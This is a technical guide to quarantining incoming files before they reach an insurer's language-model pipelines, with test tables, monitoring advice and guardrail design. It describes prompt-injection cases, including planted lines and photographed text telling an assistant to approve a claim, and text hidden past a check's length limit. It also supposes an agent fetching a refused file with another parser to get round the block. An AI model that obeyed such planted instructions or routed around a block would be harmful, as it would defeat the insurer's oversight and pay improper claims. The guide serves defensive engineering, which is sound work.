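A sandbox protects the server and other people's files, but it can't ensure that the parser reports a file's contents accurately. An attacker who has taken over the parser can make it return eight harmless paragraphs and report that it reached the end of the file. The scanner should therefore run in a different sandbox, and the pipeline should compare the parser's text with an image of the page made by another program. The insurer should also update the parser promptly, but test each new version first because an update can change how the parser treats ordinary files.

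### Testing the quarantine

The insurer needs a fixed set of test files with known correct results. It should run them after every change to a parser, scanner or access rule.

| Test file | How to make it | Expected state and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | Export a two-page letter as a PDF | Clean |
| Empty file | Create a file of zero bytes | Unresolved, no data |
| Blank page | Export a page with nothing on it | Unresolved, blank |
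| Truncated PDF | Delete the second half of a 12-page PDF | Unresolved, damaged |
| Locked PDF | Set an opening password | Unresolved, password |
| Restricted PDF | Forbid editing but set no opening password | Clean |
| Mislabelled letter | Rename a Word file "letter.txt" | Unresolved, type mismatch |
| Oversized archive | Compress 10 gigabytes of zeros | Unresolved, size limit |
| Mixed archive | Put three letters and a locked spreadsheet in a ZIP file | Unresolved, password |
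| Planted instruction | Add a line telling an assistant to approve the claim | Harmful |
| EICAR file | Download the harmless file that antivirus products detect as a test | Harmful |

The two clean files are essential because a pipeline that held everything would pass all the other tests. For each file, the test should also log in as the indexing program and try to open the original and any extracted text, because the record can show the correct state even if the access rule doesn't enforce it.

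Testers should also cause failures on purpose. They can stop the parser partway through a file, remove the scanner's read permission, or delete a file's record. They can also replace a released file with another of the same name, and on S3 they can upload a file that already has ten tags. In every case, the test passes if the indexing program can't open the file. Tika's developers supply MockParser, a fake parser that can hang, run out of memory or produce a huge amount of text on demand.

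A scanner can stop working without any change by the insurer. In the AWS forum post *GuardDuty S3 Malware Protection plans show active but never scan objects*, a user reports that GuardDuty appeared active but had stopped scanning. Its logs contained health checks but none of the reads that a scan requires. Such health checks confirm only that the service is running. The Australian Signals Directorate requires organisations to test gateways after configuration changes and at least every six months (ISM-1037), but a fault that began the day after a test could go unnoticed for half a year. To catch faults sooner, the insurer could send the EICAR file and the planted instruction through the live system every hour, and call an engineer if either is not flagged as harmful.

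Between tests, the most useful number to watch is the share of files left unresolved. AWS's *S3 object scan status metrics in CloudWatch* lists counts of completed, failed and skipped scans, with skipped scans divided by cause into unsupported files and missing permissions. An operator can set an alarm on any of these counts. They don't show who sent a file or what format it was in, so the insurer should count files by sender and format from its own records.

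The breakdown matters because totals hide faults at a single source. Suppose a broker sends 100 files a day, of which 3 are normally unresolved, and the number rises to 40 after the broker buys a new scanner. The insurer's total goes from 300 to 337, or from 3% to 3.4% of all files, which could easily be mistaken for a busy day. Among the broker's own files, the unresolved share rises from 3% to 40%.

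An alarm at 10 unresolved files out of a broker's 100 would catch this on the first day. If files fail independently, a broker with a normal rate of 3% reaches 10 by chance on about one day in 1,100, so an insurer with 100 such brokers would get a false alarm roughly every 11 days. For someone who sends five files a day, one locked PDF is 20% of the day's files, so the insurer should combine a few weeks of that sender's files before setting an alarm.

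A sudden fall in the unresolved share needs an alarm too. If the share drops from 3% to almost nothing overnight, the likely cause is a new parser returning gibberish for files it can't read, or files reaching the index without inspection. Policyholders are unlikely to have all stopped sending photographs and locked files at once. The operator can test for a bypass by comparing the number of files the mail server received with the number of records, then checking that every file in the index has a record marked clean or released.

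## Applying the rule in pipelines that feed language models

Documents can also reach the insurer's language model by routes other than the claims mailbox. An overnight job may load a folder of old contracts into the retrieval index, or a claims handler may drop a letter into a chat window. An agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step, may download the terms from a builder's website. The last chance to stop any of these files is usually a guardrail, a program that screens text just before the model receives it.

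### Loading an index in bulk

In a bulk load, the pipeline should accept or quarantine each file after parsing it and before the indexing program splits the text into passages. The check delays only that file's passages. Nobody watches an overnight job, so the operator learns the outcome the next morning from whatever record the software leaves.

Those records vary a lot. LlamaIndex and LangChain are free programming libraries whose loaders turn a folder of files into text for a language model. Azure AI Search, Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's file search and Cloudflare's AI Search are hosted services that parse the files and also keep the index. The defaults below come mainly from LlamaIndex's *Simple directory reader*, Cloudflare's *Indexing error codes*, AWS's *KnowledgeBaseDocumentDetail* and documentation from LangChain, Microsoft and OpenAI.

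| Software | Unsupported file type | Locked file | File with no text | Other files in the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex folder reader | Reads the bytes as text | Prints a message and skips the file, if the parser raises an error | No error | Continue |
| LangChain folder loader | Error | Error, if the parser raises one | No error | Stop |
| Azure AI Search (Microsoft) | Error | Error | Possibly a warning from a later step | Stop, unless the operator allows errors |
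| Bedrock (AWS) | "IGNORED" | Probably "FAILED" or "IGNORED" | Unclear, so test it | Continue |
| OpenAI file search | "unsupported_file" | No specific code | No specific code | Continue |
| Cloudflare AI Search | "unsupported_type" | "file_is_password_locked" | "file_content_empty" or "markdown_conversion_empty" | Continue |

When a parser raises an error, LlamaIndex's reader returns an empty list for that file, then joins the lists for the whole folder into one. A locked contract is therefore missing from the results, and the calling program can detect this only by comparing them with its own list of files. The reader does raise an error if a library it needs is missing, but Tika may not.

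LlamaIndex's folder reader chooses a parser by the file's extension and, according to the user guide *SimpleDirectoryReader*, treats files with any other extension as text. It decodes a builder's drawing as UTF-8 and drops every byte that isn't valid. The returned text will therefore always pass a UTF-8 validity test, so the pipeline has to test the original bytes. A zero-byte file named "letter.txt" comes back as one document with no characters, so counting documents won't reveal that it was empty. By default the reader also ignores subfolders, where the files from an unpacked ZIP attachment might be. In a separate guide, LlamaIndex advises companies to flag or quarantine doubtful OCR text rather than ingest it silently, but the folder reader has no quarantine.

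LangChain's loader takes the opposite approach and fails the whole load if one file raises an error. If each file has a 3% chance of raising an error, a folder of 100 has about a 5% chance of loading. An operator who needs the remaining files will probably turn on the `silent_errors` option, which logs a warning and skips the failed file. With this option on, if a parser returns pages one at a time and fails on page 8, the calling program has already received seven pages, and nothing marks them as part of a longer document.

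Operators of Azure AI Search face similar pressure. According to Microsoft's guide for its Chinese cloud, the indexer stops at the first file of an unsupported type, such as an audio recording, although an earlier passage describes it as reporting the error and moving on. Operators can set a limit on the number of errors allowed, or set it to −1 to allow any number. Microsoft recommends a limit of zero for production systems. If the insurer pointed such an indexer at its raw mail, one policyholder's voice message could keep other policyholders' letters out of the index. The indexer should read only the quarantine's delivery store, where errors are rare enough to justify stopping for one.

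Allowing errors in Azure can also exclude files from later runs, because the indexer then skips any file that previously took too long. Even with the strict setting, long documents may lose their endings, such as the amendments often found at the back of a contract. On the Basic plan, Microsoft's indexer keeps only the first 64,000 characters of a document, or about 32 pages of 2,000 characters, and gives a warning that doesn't stop indexing.

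An ingestion job can finish without indexing every file. *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study exercise, describes a hypothetical Bedrock job that completes after indexing 39,880 of 40,000 files. The operator can tell from the total that 120 are missing, but not which ones. In *Can we know which are the exact failed files in AWS Bedorck*, a user with this problem learns that the file names are in separate logs, apparently only for jobs that start after someone turns logging on. AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs* shows that each file's log entry has a status, a list of reasons and a count of passages created or failed.

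The stated reason for ignoring a file may be wrong. In *bedrock data automation failing*, Bedrock ignored two recordings, and the stated reason was their format. The user doubted this because the same files had worked in another part of the service.

Some files are ingested with a part missing. Bedrock has a "PARTIALLY_INDEXED" status for them. Oracle's *Ingesting Data Source Data in Generative AI Agents* says a job can end as "Completed, with failures" because, among other causes, the service couldn't ingest a table in a PDF but ingested the rest. If that PDF is a repair bill, the model can find the builder's name and address but not what he charged. The insurer should treat a partial status as unresolved.

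Cloudflare's codes are the most useful of these for a quarantine because each one suggests a remedy. With the other products, the insurer can get similar information by loading files one at a time with errors turned on, and recording each file as unresolved before loading it.

### A file uploaded in chat

When a claims handler uploads a letter in a chat window, the chat program must wait for a verdict on the file before adding any of its contents to the conversation. Chat programs usually send the earlier conversation back to the model with each new question, so a single planted instruction can affect every later answer. The handler can ask about other things in the meantime, but questions about the letter have to wait.

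The fact that an employee uploaded the file says little about its safety, since a claimant may have written it.

An upload can succeed before the file has been processed. Cloudflare accepts a file and then processes it in the background, and any failure appears only in the logs and the file's status. OpenAI's file search also has separate statuses for files in progress, completed, cancelled and failed. Suppose the letter takes 20 seconds to process and the handler asks her question after five. If the program assumes the letter is ready once the upload succeeds, it will search an index that doesn't yet contain the letter, and the model may reply that the policyholder never mentioned a leak. The program should wait for the "completed" status and then apply the insurer's own checks, such as the page count.

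The handler is at the screen, so she can often fix the problem within a minute if she knows what it is. A message such as "This PDF needs a password" or "Pages 4 to 12 are scans that nobody has read" lets her see what to do. The program should display this message itself, because a model that has received no text may guess at the letter's contents from her question.

A handler needs an informative error code to deal with a failed file properly. In *Vector store file uploads instantly failing with generic server_error since last night*, a user of OpenAI's service reports that every Word file and PDF failed at once with the code "server_error", while web pages and plain formatted text loaded normally. Another user reproduced the fault and found that the upload itself had worked. A handler who saw only that code might ask the policyholder for a new copy of a letter that had nothing wrong with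 it. The pattern across file types was better evidence that the service was at fault.

### A document fetched by an agent

Suppose an agent is preparing to pay for the burst pipe and needs the builder's terms from his website. The download tool, the ordinary program that fetches files for the agent, should give the verdict on the file. The model then receives either inspected text or a notice that the file is unresolved. If the file is unresolved, the agent can carry on with steps that don't depend on the terms, such as checking the policyholder's address, but it can't make the payment until the file is resolved.

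If the tool returned an empty string, the model might act as if the builder had no special terms. It is safer to return a fixed sentence, such as "This document could not be read, and its contents are unknown." The tool should leave out the file's name and any error message from the website, since either could contain an instruction.

A website can also return the wrong page without an error. If the builder's terms are behind a login, the agent may receive a form asking for a username. The scanner finds nothing harmful in the form's text and returns a clean verdict, although nobody has read the terms. Cloudflare's crawler, which indexes whole websites, has separate codes for blocked pages, redirects to a different site and empty pages. A download tool could use the same categories. It would still miss a login form that arrives as an ordinary web page, so it should also check that a link to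 a PDF has produced a PDF.

If one tool refuses a file, an agent that can also run commands might download the original and open it with a different parser, and the uninspected text would then reach the model. All the agent's tools should therefore reach outside files through the same inspection program. A tool that runs code should have no other connection to the internet and no access to the quarantine.

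The person who gave the agent its task should see any unresolved documents listed next to the result. Otherwise a completed task looks as though the agent had read everything it needed.

### A guardrail in front of the model

A guardrail runs each time the insurer's software calls the model, so the call has to wait for its result. Some designs save time by starting the guardrail and the model together and holding back the model's answer until the guardrail finishes. If the guardrail takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes two, this adds no delay. In an agent, the program must also hold back any action the model requests, because an action such as a payment is hard to reverse.

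A guardrail must be able to report that it has not checked something. Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search shows how a check can be missed without stopping the job. Azure calls each processing step a "skill", and one of its built-in skills detects personal data. If the text that a built-in skill requires is missing, the indexer skips the skill, gives a warning and continues. Custom skills, which an operator writes, are riskier because Azure treats all their inputs as optional. A custom check for planted instructions would therefore run on a scanned page with no text, and could easily report that it had found no instructions. If the text is too long for a skill, the skill processes only the part that fits, again with a warning. An attacker who knew the limit could put the instruction after it.

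Azure handles timeouts more strictly. A custom skill that takes longer than 30 seconds produces an error, which counts towards the limit that stops the job. The operator can extend the timeout to 230 seconds.

To catch less obvious failures, the guardrail should return its findings along with the number of characters it read. The calling program can compare that count with the number it sent, and can split long text into pieces that each need a verdict. If a message has an attachment but the guardrail received no text from it, the attachment is unresolved.

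The record should also distinguish a refusal from a failure. Cloudflare's indexing service uses one code when its guardrail blocks a document and another when its gateway has received too many requests, so the insurer's pipeline can record a blocked document as harmful and one that hit the request limit as unresolved.

When a guardrail call fails, the program can retry it. If 1% of calls fail independently, three attempts will all fail about once in a million times. During an outage, every attempt fails, and the program should show the user a message saying that the check didn't finish and the model hasn't received her question. In a long outage, the insurer could reasonably apply the hold-or-release rule by letting its own staff's typed questions through while still holding text from outside documents, because a claims handler's question is much less likely to contain an attack than a stranger's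 PDF.

### When the check reads text and the model sees the page

Many language models can read images. Some services accept a whole PDF and may give the model images of its pages, the extracted text or both. A scanner in front of such a service often reads only the extracted text. If a claimant submits a photograph of a written instruction for any automated assistant to approve the claim, the model receives the instruction even though the scanner had no text to check.

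The `may_read` function in the quarantine doesn't prevent every case of this, because it ties the verdict to the original file. After the scanner has passed a file's text, a later program may open the original and send its pages to the model as images, including any drawing or handwriting that the parser ignored. The model should receive only the representation that was inspected, and a second function can enforce this:

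```python
def may_send(record, data):
    return (record is not None
            and record.state in READABLE
            and sha256(data) in record.inspected)
```

Here `record.inspected` holds the hash of every piece of text and every page image that a check or a reviewer has examined. The original PDF's hash isn't in it, so the program can't send the PDF to an outside service for conversion. The insurer has to convert the PDF to text or images itself, inspect them, and send exactly those.

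Sending only text is the simplest option and is enough for most letters, but it leaves out signatures, handwritten notes and photos, such as one of a collapsed ceiling. A PDF's embedded text can also differ from what the page shows. When the model needs a page's visual content, the pipeline can render the page as a single image, run OCR on it, scan the extracted text and send the model that same image.

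This still leaves a gap, because the scanner checks only the OCR output, while the model reads the image directly and may make out pale or distorted words that OCR missed. Checking every page with a second image-reading model would narrow the gap. If the insurer's 6,000 daily PDFs average four pages and each page costs half a cent to check, this would cost $120 a day, the same as eight manual reviews. What is on a page can also mislead the checking model, so it should have no tools and should return only a verdict.

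An insurer that uses an outside service may not know what the model receives. It can find out by submitting a test PDF that shows one code number in a picture and contains a different number as invisible text, then asking for the code. If the answer is the number in the picture, the model probably saw the page. If it is the other number, the service extracted the text. Liu and Ming used their test files in a similar way, to infer which parser a service was likely running. The insurer should repeat the test with a long document, since one of the services Liu and Ming studied appeared to switch from images to text as documents grew longer.

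### Answers that leave out a withheld file

Suppose the insurer's contract with a builder sets an hourly rate of $80, and an amendment lowers it to $65 from 1 March. The amendment arrives as a locked PDF and goes into quarantine. In April, a claims handler asks what the builder may charge, and the model finds the old contract and answers $80. If she asks whether the contract has an amendment, it may answer no. A program that compares the model's answers with the retrieved passages would pass both, because they agree with everything in the index.

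Admitting the amendment unread wouldn't correct the answers, since a locked file adds no text. Sometimes, though, the quarantine causes the omission. If the parser has extracted the amendment's text but the scanner is down, releasing the file would give the model the right rate. The hold-or-release rule should then include the cost of wrong answers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone relies on the old rate during the wait and costs the insurer $1,000. This adds an expected $50 to the $15 cost of review, so holding the file is worthwhile only if a harmful file would cost more than about $4,300, up from $1,000. If a notice about the unread file prevented nine in ten of these mistakes, the threshold would fall to about $1,300.

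Some products already keep a list that could supply such a notice. Moveworks' *Ingested Knowledge* describes an "ingestion trail" that shows the step at which a record failed, for instance because a file contained only images. This helps an administrator, but a claims handler needs the information next to the answer. The insurer's program could add a line such as "One document from this builder, received on 3 March, has not been read." It can match the file to the contract by the sender's address or a contract number in the email.

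Some withheld files won't match anything, and the program can at best show how many there are. It should show the notice only to people who are allowed to see the contract, because the existence of a document can be confidential.

#### Old versions

Once the amendment passes inspection, the model still has to use the rate that applies. According to Microsoft, Azure AI Search identifies a document by its path by default, so a new file with the same path should update the old entry. A file named "contract-amended.pdf" instead becomes a second entry alongside "contract.pdf", and a search may return passages from either. By default, LlamaIndex's folder reader leaves a file's creation and modification dates out of the text the model receives, which makes it harder to choose between them.

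Those dates would be unreliable anyway, since copying a file can change them. The insurer should label each passage with the dates between which its terms apply. It shouldn't delete the old contract, because the builder can still charge $80 an hour for work he did in February.

While the amendment is unread, the pipeline should mark the old contract as possibly out of date but keep it searchable. If the pipeline removed a contract from the index whenever it received an amendment it couldn't read, anyone could empty the index by emailing the insurer locked PDFs called "amendment".

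#### Declining to answer

Whether an unread file should stop the system from answering depends on the question. "No amendment exists" is a claim about all the documents on the contract, so a single unread one undermines it. "The policyholder reported the leak on 3 March" needs only the letter in which she reported it, and another document is unlikely to change it. The hourly rate falls between these cases, because the old contract supports an answer but a later document could change the rate. The system could give the old rate with its date and the notice about the unread file, and let the handler decide whether to wait.

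A program can't easily sort answers into these groups, and a language model may sort them wrongly. A cruder rule is safer for decisions about money. While a claim has an unread document, the system neither pays nor refuses it automatically. With an average of 90 files waiting and, say, 20,000 open claims, the rule would affect at most 0.45% of claims on average if each file concerned only one claim. An unread contract with a builder would affect more claims because it covers all the builder's jobs.

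### Model steps that return nothing

Many pipelines also use a language model for intermediate steps, such as sorting letters by urgency or copying the total from an invoice. The next program may take an empty reply from the model to mean there was nothing to find.

In *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026), a developer describes this fault in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday, its daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and found none relevant. The model had reached its length limit partway through its reply, which was in JSON, a text format for exchanging labelled values. A repair program then turned the fragment into a valid object with the wrong labels. The scoring program found no label it recognised and gave every item its default score of zero. Two other parts of the system failed in the same way over the next three days.

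The developer proposes that the repair program should return either nothing or the part of the reply that is complete, and that the scoring program should check the labels before it uses any default. In code, the second check might look like this:

```python
def read_scores(reply, item_ids):
    if reply.hit_length_limit:
        return "unresolved"
    if set(reply.scores) != set(item_ids):
        return "unresolved"
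    return reply.scores
```

The function accepts a reply only if it contains a score for every item and for nothing else, so a zero means that the model scored that item zero.

A well-formed reply can also be empty from the start. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* is a developer's account of an automated security operations centre (SOC), which investigates signs of possible attacks. For each alert, a language model returned a verdict and the system posted a card in a team chat. When the main model's computer failed, the system switched to a backup model as designed. The backup's replies arrived without errors but contained empty verdicts, which the posting program skipped, so no cards appeared for those alerts. The dashboards showed no fault. After most of an hour without a card, a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day, which is how the developer found out.

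The system now raises an error if a verdict is empty, tries the other model, and alerts a person if both return empty verdicts. It also runs a test alert on a schedule and calls the developer if no card appears within a few minutes. The published code declares all four fields of a verdict as required, so a strict validator should have rejected the empty one, and the developer doesn't explain why it got through. An insurer should test its own validator with an empty reply, and run the quarantine's test files through any backup model before relying on it.

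These accounts don't measure how often models return incomplete replies. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) reports a small test with synthetic records of industrial shifts. A prototype gave a language model the whole record and prompted it for a summary in JSON. Every summary was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. Someone starting the next shift could have opened a summary that listed no pending tasks and assumed there were none.

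The engineers then had ordinary software copy the facts already in the record, such as times and severity levels, and asked the model only for judgements, such as which section an entry belonged in. On 15 synthetic records, this raised the share of complete summaries to 47%. In every failing case, the operator had logged no system conditions, so the affected sections had no source entries. The engineers changed the software to write an entry stating what it had examined and what it had not found, and the share rose to 73% and then 100%. They seem to have used the same 15 records to find the faults and to test the repairs, so the share may be lower on new records. A summary also counts as complete if every section has content, even if that content is wrong.

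One of the repairs could hide a failure. If the operator logged no conditions, ordinary software can count the entries and correctly record that there were none. But when the model returns no follow-up tasks, the system records how much material the model reviewed and that it identified nothing. If the model misses a leaking valve mentioned in a handover note, the summary will list nothing to follow up, and the record of the review will appear to support that. It would be safer to number the sentences in the note and require the model to answer "task" or "no task" for each. If any number is missing from the reply, the section stays unresolved. The model can still give the wrong answer for the valve, but the program will no longer treat a missing answer as a "no".
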